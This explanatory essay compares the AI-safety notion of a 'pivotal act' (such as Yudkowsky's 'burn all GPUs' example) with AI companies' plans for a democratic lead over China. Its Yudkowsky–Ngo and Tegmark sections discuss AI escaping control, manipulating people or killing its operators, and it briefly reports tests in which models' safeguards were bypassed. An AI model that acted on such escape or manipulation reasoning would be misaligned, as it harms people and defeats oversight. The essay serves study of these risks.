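# Are AI companies' plans for a democratic lead a form of pivotal act?

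## Why being first with powerful AI might settle the future

In the AI safety literature, a pivotal act is one decisive action, taken with powerful AI, that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. A democratic-lead strategy is a plan for democracies to gain and keep an advantage in AI over authoritarian states, and to use it to shape what follows. The two ideas developed in different communities, but both rest on the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI may be able to decide what everyone else can build afterwards.

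Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that exceed top human experts in most fields and run as millions of fast copies. Other writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person. Writers draw the boundaries between these terms differently.

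The idea of a pivotal act comes from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making smarter-than-human AI turn out well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued most fully for a democratic lead. It describes its mission as seeing humanity safely through the transition to transformative AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of Anthropic's main American competitors.

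### Alignment and the acute risk period

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than the people who check its work. Developers train a model on data and reward good results rather than programming its goals directly, so a system that behaves well in tests may have learned something other than what they meant to teach.

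Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), added that very different goals tend to call for the same means, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. An AI could therefore be dangerous without malice. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, includes the stock example of an AI that turns everything within its reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal.

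The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents them from doing so. Solving alignment in one laboratory does not end this period, since another laboratory may ignore the solution or apply it badly. Arbital compares the period to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. Harmless cards, such as a better chess program or a voice assistant, leave the bad aces in the deck.

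MIRI (2017) argued for dealing with this danger before anything else, because people who make irreversible decisions about the long-term future under severe time pressure will probably make them badly. In its view, humanity first needs a stable period in which to think. Reaching that period would require ending the acute risk, which MIRI thought would take some new technology, most likely developed by an AGI doing a small set of science and engineering tasks. That AGI would have to be aligned, which would be easier if it had no more capability than the job required. The project that built it would need good security, trustworthy leadership and a lead over its competitors large enough to allow time for a substantial amount of safety work. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

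MIRI was thinking about a technological lead well before AI companies wrote about democracies and China. It saw such a lead as a way to gain time for caution.

### How AI that does AI research could widen a lead

In most industries a technical lead shrinks, because copying the leader's ideas takes less work than discovering them. AI may be different, since AI can do some of the research that produces better AI. A laboratory that trains a model good at programming and running experiments can use many copies of it to search for better training methods, then use those methods to train a successor that is a better researcher. A competitor six months behind goes through the same process with weaker models, so the gap may widen.

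Bostrom put the idea into a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effective effort that goes into improving the system, whether from the project's staff, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system contributes more to this effort than all the people together.

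In one of his illustrations, human effort alone doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls as capability rises. The first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months capability has grown a thousandfold. At crossover, the leader would be about a quarter more capable than a rival six months behind on the same curve. Seventeen months later, it would be about eight times more capable, although the rival would still be six months behind.

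Bostrom meant such figures only as illustration, and they depend almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes. If it stays constant while the system does all the work of improving itself, growth is exponential and the leader's proportional advantage never changes. If each gain makes the next one proportionally harder, progress is linear and that advantage slowly shrinks. In the discussion beneath her post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace pointed out that until crossover most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed.

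Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, applies the basic idea to existing laboratories. It argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI models increasingly do this work themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. That lead would be modest in most technologies, and its importance in AI depends on how much AI models speed up the development of better ones.

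### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a lead that settles the future a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority large enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute him, lays out his argument as a series of steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. Machine intelligence is easy to improve beyond a certain point, so a capable system undergoes an "intelligence explosion", a rapidly accelerating rise in its own ability. The explosion gives the system a decisive strategic advantage, with which it determines the fate of humanity.

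Bostrom argued that the advantage of being first depends on how quickly AI goes from human-level to strongly superhuman. If that takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started, but if it takes decades, many projects will go through the transition at the same time. He looked at six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century and found that the nearest competitor arrived between one month and 60 months after the leader. Gaps of that size would be decisive in a very fast transition and unimportant in a very slow one. For anything in between, he thought either result was possible.

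*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual reasoning about how superior AI would become superior power: automated research yields novel weapons and defences, until the leading state can neutralise its adversaries quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then keep its position indefinitely. The best-known comparison is from *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, with weapons that were better but not extraordinary. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

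The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological gap does to a conventional army, but much weaker evidence about states that could respond to defeat with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believed the advantage would hold even against nuclear-armed states, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that AI may improve continuously, with no single step large enough to let the leader dominate rivals one step behind, let alone undermine a nuclear deterrent. Rivals could also steal the leader's models, since AI companies' security falls well short of what would keep out a determined state. And a government that expected to be subjugated would have strong reason to sabotage or bomb the project first.

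In the discussion under Grace's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change, especially an unexpected one, could give one project a decisive advantage. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

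The technology analyst Dan Wang is sceptical on other grounds. In a letter of December 2025, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he judged Chinese laboratories to be behind American ones, though not by years, and well placed to follow them to superintelligence. He thought that unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. The Lowy Institute article adds that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the United States was fighting a total war and used it, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

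The nuclear case therefore does not clearly support either side. A lead gives its holder an opportunity, but the holder still has to decide what to do with it. The United States was the only nuclear power for about four years and did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons.

### Compute, export controls and distillation

The size of a lead also depends on how quickly others can catch up, and the leader's government has some influence over that. The most important physical input to AI is compute, the advanced chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Companies in the United States and allied countries design and make the most capable chips. Talent and data also matter, but Anthropic considers them of little use to a developer with too few chips.

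Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI access to named countries. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep an edge (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). For years the controls covered chip sales but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in foreign data centres. To close this gap, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

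Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities at much lower cost. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones. Companies call it a distillation attack when somebody does it without permission, and Anthropic accuses laboratories in China of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, which is a reason to treat its account of how much they gain with some care. A lead in models may be harder to keep than a lead in chips, because a company that sells access to its model also gives customers outputs they can use to train their own models.

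### The problem of the next builder

If one laboratory builds powerful AI and aligns it correctly, its care does not protect anyone from the next builder. A year later, a less patient or less skilled laboratory might build a system that escapes its control. Or a dictator might solve alignment and have an AI that does exactly what he wants. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, and Anthropic warns that powerful AI may free them from this dependence.

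One possible way to stop the next builder is a pivotal act, which means using the first safe system to do something that ends the danger. Another is a democratic lead, which means keeping authoritarian rivals far enough behind that democracies can set the rules. A third is for the competitors to agree on limits. Since 2023, MIRI has itself sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

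The two leading powers, the United States and China, have agreed to much less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, which was to meet by November. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. None of these steps would prevent either country from building a more powerful system.

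The main dates are these:

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2017: MIRI, strategy for ending the acute risk period
- October 2022: United States, broad controls on advanced chip exports to China
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*
- May 2026: Anthropic, *2028*
- September 2026: United States and China, agreement to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"
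- 16 November 2026: US Commerce Department, rule on remote access to chips
- November 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Shenzhen meeting

Whether the democratic lead is a pivotal act depends on how the two compare in who acts, what the actor does to its rivals, who authorises the action, and how long the result lasts.

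## What a pivotal act is and why it was proposed

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion years stand for everything humanity and its descendants might do with the future. The definition does not specify who acts, whether anyone else agreed, or whether the act harms anyone. A pivotal act may involve force against a rival, but the definition does not require it.

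Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, coined the term "pivotal act". "Pivotal" originally covered both an AI saving humanity and an AI wiping it out. This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably far easier than saving it, so the question "how hard is it to do something pivotal?" had two very different answers. By late 2021, alignment researchers used the word only for good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning events that secure a good outcome for humanity or drastically raise the chance of one. Arbital now calls the corresponding bad events existential catastrophes.

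The term was slow to spread. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon (2022) dates the Arbital entry to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss the idea only from 2020. The term became much more common after late 2021, when MIRI published conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. Raemon thought most people had picked up the meaning from context without reading the entry.

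### Why the definition is guarded

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, which means that people should take particular care not to stretch it. The worry is that people who learn their project matters less than they had thought may argue that it is still relevant by some indirect route.

Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety because advanced AI might kill everyone. An applicant would rather write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, because he knows he can finish that paper. He argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slow growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that this hostility would make an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if each step is true, so many other things affect growth and hostility that the paper would hardly change the chance of a catastrophe.

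Another of Arbital's examples is an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. This might be very safe and would certainly help mathematicians. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world, so building the AI wouldn't reduce the danger. Arbital says that if someone found such a theorem, MIRI would make this kind of AI a high research priority.

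### Cards, uploaded researchers and a world government

Arbital separates pivotal acts from merely useful ones using its analogy of a deck of cards, in which good superintelligences are red aces and disastrous ones are black aces. Whether an event counts as pivotal depends on how it changes the deck.

| Change to the deck | Classification |
|---|---|
| The dealing becomes 1% slower or faster | Not significant |
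| The chance of a red ace rises from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| The share of aces that are red rises from 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
| A joker permanently prevents any ace from appearing | Astronomically significant, but not necessarily good |

An act that raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point can therefore be well worth doing without being pivotal. Arbital gives no cut-off between a gain of one point and a gain of eighty, so cases in between are a matter of judgement.

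In Arbital's clearest example of a pivotal act, the rest of the world keeps developing AI. The developers of one AI have barred it from modelling human minds in detail, but it can still design molecular nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They use the device to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of work takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but Arbital counts the act as pivotal because they would no longer be in an equal-speed race with the rest of the world and would have almost unlimited time to check their work. They would also be the only uploaded researchers in existence, whereas the trucking paper would be one small influence among thousands.

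The example involves no attack. Other laboratories keep their chips and continue their research, but they fall too far behind to catch up on the most important problem.

Arbital does not count a cure for cancer, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a billion-dollar profit on the stock market as pivotal. It lists a "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime for 'dangerous' technologies" as a borderline case without explaining why, but the reason may be that the card test gives no clear answer. The government would be the joker that stops the dealing if its monitoring found every project that could produce a superintelligence, but it would only slow the dealing if it missed some projects or fell apart after ten years. The joker could also be a bad card, since a world government could become a tyranny or forbid a superintelligence that would have done enormous good.

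This is the only political arrangement on Arbital's lists, and it needs no advanced AI. It suggests that sufficiently effective institutions could in principle do what a pivotal act does. The effect of a pivotal act also doesn't have to be permanent. Arbital's possible pivotal acts include an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. People disagree about how much time such an act would have to provide.

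### The argument that someone must perform one

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who was more hopeful about alignment. MIRI published the transcript as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). Yudkowsky set out much of the same reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. His case for a pivotal act can be put in four steps:

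1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to.
2. Persuasion and agreement will not stop all of them.
3. An AI too weak to be dangerous cannot stop them either.
4. Someone must therefore align a powerful AI well enough for it to do one limited thing that does stop them.

Yudkowsky expects other developers to catch up with the first because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. In *AGI Ruin* he estimated that five more actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. In the debate with Ngo he said that, even in the best case, the period when only a few actors have AGI would last between three months and two years. These figures are his judgement and were not derived from data.

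The step also assumes that a misaligned AI could kill everyone. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might ...* objects that if everyone in today's society suddenly died, the transformative AI (TAI) would probably doom itself too. This is a good objection if the AI still needs people to run power stations and replace broken hardware. But Yudkowsky has in mind an AI that first makes itself independent of human industry, for instance with self-replicating nanomachines. Whether his deadline is realistic therefore depends largely on how soon an AI could do that. An AI that could not yet survive alone might still kill everyone by miscalculation, but it would have a strong reason not to try.

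**Persuasion and agreement.** Yudkowsky argued that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, because chips and algorithms would go on improving until weaker actors could build the same system. Removing the deadline would require progress in both to stop completely, everywhere on Earth. In 2022 he saw little sign of even the main actors holding back, since the leaders of some large laboratories openly dismissed talk of AGI safety (he gave Facebook AI Research as an example).

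In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested two ways that might make agreement easier. One was to monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without suspecting each other of racing in secret. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would frighten the most important decision-makers into slowing progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries do not accept such monitoring, and that any monitoring they did accept would fail once the know-how spread. If monitoring were possible, he said, people could already do it without AI. He thought an AI persuasive enough to win over the decision-makers would have to be superhumanly good at manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align.

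They ended the discussion there, with Ngo saying that they probably disagreed about geopolitics but that he had more to contribute on how minds work. The step that matters most for governments thus received only a few lines in a conversation spanning two long sessions. Yudkowsky based his answer on a reading of history that he did not explain in detail. MIRI has since come to favour an international halt, so it evidently no longer dismisses agreement as hopeless.

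Yudkowsky argued that "There are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason could not stop every other developer in the world. He reasoned that stopping them takes a lot of power, and that people cannot do it today with their own abilities. They would need an AI that can work out things they cannot, and such an AI would be too capable for weakness to make it safe. A sponge is very safe, he wrote in *AGI Ruin*, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He thought the same of more respectable proposals, such as using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter.

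Ngo doubted that the choice was so stark. In a later statement of his case, he observed that AIs far from general intelligence had already met several of the field's "grand challenges". In the debate, he proposed a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and competition, and he saw no reason why a network trained on mathematics or science should seek power as people do. Such a network might be brilliant for a few hours or days and then become incoherent, as the language model GPT-3 did in long texts. It could do excellent research and still be incapable of a campaign to take over the world.

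Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He said that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, he would switch to that line of research at once. But an AI that solved alignment would have to think about AI code and human psychology, both of which he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He also expected training for one ability to produce related ones, just as developers who train a system to drive red cars get one that can drive blue cars, whether they want it or not. When Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people, Yudkowsky answered that if an AI designing nanomachines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, it would kill them.

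They did find one question on which Yudkowsky said his view might depend, which was whether designing useful nanomachines is the same kind of problem as predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AI AlphaFold 2 predicts those shapes and is not dangerous. If the two problems were of the same kind, developers might be able to design nanomachines with an equally safe successor. Yudkowsky thought the problems were different, but could not fully explain how he knew. The claim that no weak AI can do the job therefore depends heavily on an intuition about which abilities an AI gains together, and Ngo did not share it.

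According to Arbital, the central question for limited AI is which pivotal act would let developers build a much safer system by limiting it to that act and little else. Yudkowsky set a low standard for safety, writing in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that carried out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky did not think developers were on course to meet even that standard. They train AI systems by letting them fail many times and correcting them, but no one can rehearse an act that transforms the world. A system would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well on its first attempt in dangerous ones it had never faced. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, a pivotal act requires something he thinks nobody can yet do. The case for a single drastic act becomes weaker if alignment is much easier, because developers might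 then have other options. Yudkowsky would answer that even if alignment were easy, a careless developer might not bother with it.

### Melting all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was destroying the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. In his debate with Ngo, an AI would design self-replicating nanomachines and release them into the open air, where they would find and melt every GPU and do nothing else. *AGI Ruin* calls this "burn all GPUs".

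He said on both occasions that he would not want to do this. The machines would have to operate all over the Earth's surface, among people, animals and essential equipment, and getting every detail right would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He had an easier act in mind but did not reveal it, because he thought every act powerful enough to work was outside what politicians or the public would accept. The GPU example gave a rough idea of how powerful and shocking the real proposal was, and if anyone was outraged by it, he could truthfully answer that he did not plan to do it.

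Yudkowsky also used the example to test other people's alignment proposals. He would ask how a proposed method could help align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thought many proposals failed, either because the system would be far too weak or because the method would not work on one that was strong enough.

Melting the chips once probably would not be enough. Ordinary processors can do some of the same work, and engineers could design new chips that the nanomachines would not detect. To clearly count as a pivotal act, the plan would also have to prevent anyone from building new GPU clusters, so that development stayed suspended until whoever controlled the nanomachines allowed it to resume. In practice, this would be continuing control over everyone else's computing rather than a single act. Bombing every chip factory would not qualify on its own, because people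 would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same danger again.

Yudkowsky kept his real proposal private, which avoided arguments over an example he did not believe in but made his position harder to assess. Outsiders cannot tell whether his preferred act would harm other developers more or less than melting their chips, or whether any government might agree to it. Meanwhile, the chip-melting example has shaped how people understand the term "pivotal act". Mayer (2023) complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many people hear it as a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI.

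### Strict and loose senses

In the strict sense, a pivotal act is an action taken with powerful AI that decisively settles a good outcome or greatly raises its probability. The AI requirement comes from Yudkowsky's argument that if people could end the danger without AI, they could start now, and not from the wording of the definition. Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes a way of enhancing human intelligence that would make the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone else, which might not involve AI.

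In the loose sense, a pivotal act is any single drastic act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one, such as by stopping rival AI projects. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes it as one large act that is enough to make this change, and which need not involve AI. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) criticises a narrower plan, in which an institution uses AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force.

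Everyday usage is somewhere between the two. According to the introductory page *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the term typically refers to a unilateral act that uses powerful AI to try to reduce existential risk significantly, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. "Unilateral" here means without the agreement of the other developers or their governments. Arbital's definition doesn't include that condition, although most of the well-known examples meet it.

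Whether an act counts as pivotal can depend on which sense is used. Bombing rivals' data centres with ordinary aircraft could be a pivotal act for a government in the loose sense but not in the strict one. Uploading the fifty researchers is a pivotal act in the strict sense, although it stops nobody. A plan that only delays rivals by a few years is the hardest to classify. People often call such plans pivotal, but they meet Arbital's definition only if the delay makes a good outcome much more likely, which depends on how the time is used.

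### Whether the term invites heroic plans

Some critics would rather abandon the term than protect its meaning. They argue that it draws a line across a continuous range of actions by calling only a few of them pivotal, which encourages people to think up heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, each of which keeps a failure from spreading, and safety in complicated systems usually comes from measures like these rather than from heroic acts. A special-forces team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, but nobody would design a power station to rely on that.

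The critics also suspect that the term leads people to replace a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Nanomachines hunting for GPUs are easier to picture than thousands of changes in engineering practice, law and commercial incentives, but the nanomachines may be much less likely to work. One critic challenged defenders of the idea to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

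Defenders reply that AGI has no close precedent, so the lack of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence about whether this situation calls for one. In their view, a general rule against heroism is right most of the time but doesn't help identify the exceptions. They also value the term because it requires people to explain how their plan would end the acute risk period. Otherwise, a researcher could pursue many projects that sound helpful but still leave the next developer free to cause a catastrophe.

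Ngo made a related complaint in the 2021 debate, saying that the framing "builds in doom by default". It starts from a world that will end unless someone does something extraordinary, so an optimist has to name the extraordinary thing. Yudkowsky thought this demand was fair. In his experience, many people were optimistic only because they supposed that something less dangerous would be enough.

Much of this dispute is about whether small improvements add up. By the card test, an act that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% is not pivotal. Forty such acts would raise it to 90% if their effects added together and people completed them all in time. The critics think a good future will probably come about roughly this way, helped by companies' own interest in AI that does what they want. Yudkowsky expects people to run out of such acts, or of time, long before they complete forty.

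## What AI companies mean by a democratic lead

Dario Amodei made the case for a democratic lead in a few paragraphs of a 2024 essay. By 2026, Anthropic had expanded it into a policy paper with a target date and a list of requests to governments. Both texts argue that democracies should get ahead of authoritarian states and use that lead to set terms. They differ on how large the lead should be and on what rivals would have to give up.

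### The entente passage

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote mostly about what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and mental illness if everything went well. He began by explaining that Anthropic usually talks more about risks partly because he thought it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". In his plan for international politics, a coalition of states would lead, though the plan would need close cooperation between governments and private AI companies.

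Amodei believed that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. Otherwise authoritarian states might overpower them, and nobody could prevent human rights abuses inside those states. Preventing abuses in other countries is a much larger aim than self-defence, and it affects the whole plan.

His "current guess" at the best method was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. It has four steps:

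1. A coalition of democracies seeks "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. It secures its own supply chain, scales quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
3. It offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
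4. As other countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by accepting the same bargain, which means giving up the competition, receiving the benefits and not having to fight a stronger opponent.

Amodei compared the entente's offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. But countries that turned down the entente's offer would face a coalition with military superiority over them.

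If the plan succeeded, democracies might be able to turn their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage". Amodei called the most optimistic result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when many in the West believed liberal democracy had won for good. The coalition would need only a temporary lead at first, which might become permanent. Amodei said this would be very difficult and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance the carrot and the stick.

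Amodei also hoped that the coalition's lead would change how authoritarian countries are governed. Democratic governments could use better AI to counter propaganda and give people in autocracies sources of information that their rulers lacked the technical means to block. He imagined a superhumanly effective AI version of Srđa Popović in everyone's pocket. Popović helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and has written about how dissidents can break a dictator's hold on a population. Amodei expected a long struggle and did not claim that the dissidents would win.

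"Scaling quickly" is the most disputed phrase in the passage. In the AI industry, it means training larger models with more compute, as fast as a company can obtain it. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that the phrase is "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. The entente is a plan both to build powerful AI and to stop others from building it. Someone who supports denying chips to China could still oppose scaling quickly at home, but Amodei's strategy includes both.

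### Why a balance of power would not be enough

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. If one country's military controlled them and other countries had nothing similar, he could not see how the others would defend themselves. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. His remedies include denying China chips, arming democracies with AI, and limiting what democratic governments may do with it at home.

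Amodei also explains in the essay why he would not be satisfied if several countries had equally powerful AI. Even if none of them could conquer the others, each government could use its AI to repress its own population, which would have nothing comparable to resist with. Billions of people might then live under governments they could never remove. He compared this situation to the rival blocs in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

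It is less clear that a democratic lead would help those people. The British commentator Richard D. North made this objection to the entente passage a year earlier, in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (2025). He argued that even if the West had better AI, authoritarian governments could do a great deal of harm with primitive AI, at home and abroad. They already control broadcasting and telephones quite effectively. If he is right, a government does not need the world's best model to watch its citizens, and a lead of a year or two would protect democracies from conquest more than it would protect Chinese dissidents from surveillance. Amodei's answer depends on how the coalition uses its lead, since he believes a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit such abuses.

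Amodei also changed his emphasis on how AI improves itself. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine, because greater intelligence brings diminishing returns and other factors eventually limit what it can achieve. By January 2026, he was reporting that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code and was already substantially speeding up the company's work on its next models. He thought AI might build its own successors without human help within one or two years, and he warned of a "runaway advantage" that others would find difficult to overcome.

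In the 2024 plan, democracies turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one through alliances and offers of benefits. If AI research carried out by AI widens the gap, some of the advantage becomes lasting without diplomacy. This makes the timing of a lead more important, because a country that is slightly ahead at the right moment may end up much further ahead.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic turned this reasoning into a proposal for American policy in *2028*. The paper argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China in the capabilities of their best models if they acted that year. Anthropic put the existing lead at several months or more, so the proposal would probably at least double it. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and says the United States and its allies need the lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian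 states.

Anthropic's first argument for a larger lead concerns repression and military power. It expects governments to put new AI capabilities into military use within weeks, and AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, and developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses.

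The paper also argues that a close race would make AI less safe. Companies nearly level with their rivals would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. MIRI had likewise wanted the leader to be far enough ahead to do safety work, although it had in mind a single project rather than a group of countries.

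Anthropic supports this argument with evidence about Chinese developers. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of getting round models' safeguards and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards.

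These findings are a good reason to worry about what Chinese models would do in the wrong hands, but they are not evidence that Chinese competition makes American companies less careful, which Anthropic's argument about racing requires. That claim is a plausible prediction about how companies and governments would react to pressure, but the paper does not measure the effect.

Even with a wide lead over China, American companies would still be racing one another. In Anthropic's preferred future, a few laboratories, all of them American, share the frontier, the most advanced level of AI. Each could still lose customers to the others if it delayed a model for further tests. The paper says that a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but none of its requests would require companies to use that time for safety work. Anthropic has supported such requirements elsewhere. In *Policy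 on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for binding regulation of AI like that for cars, aircraft and drugs, while keeping the plan for a coalition that denies its adversaries access to supply chains, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Another difficulty with using a lead for caution is that doing so shortens the lead. If the leading companies stopped for a year to test a dangerous model, a 12-month lead would disappear and a 24-month lead would be halved. The democracies therefore face a tradeoff between extending their lead and using it for safety.

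In a ChinaTalk interview, Amodei acknowledged much of this problem. He agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He also said that Americans had to protect themselves from the AI systems they built, and that his attempt to address both concerns "may be futile".

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark calls the competition a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose if either builds AGI that nobody can control. He wants each country to ban uncontrollable AGI for its own protection while developing AI tools that people can control. Tegmark and Amodei agree that developers could lose control of powerful AI, and they differ mainly over how likely this is. If it is unlikely, being second to an authoritarian state could be the greater danger,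 but if it is likely, a two-year lead mainly determines whose AI escapes human control first.

### The compute figures

Anthropic is confident in a longer lead mainly because of chips. It cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its Chinese competitor. The analysis found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Google and Amazon are also making more of their own chips, which adds to the American total.

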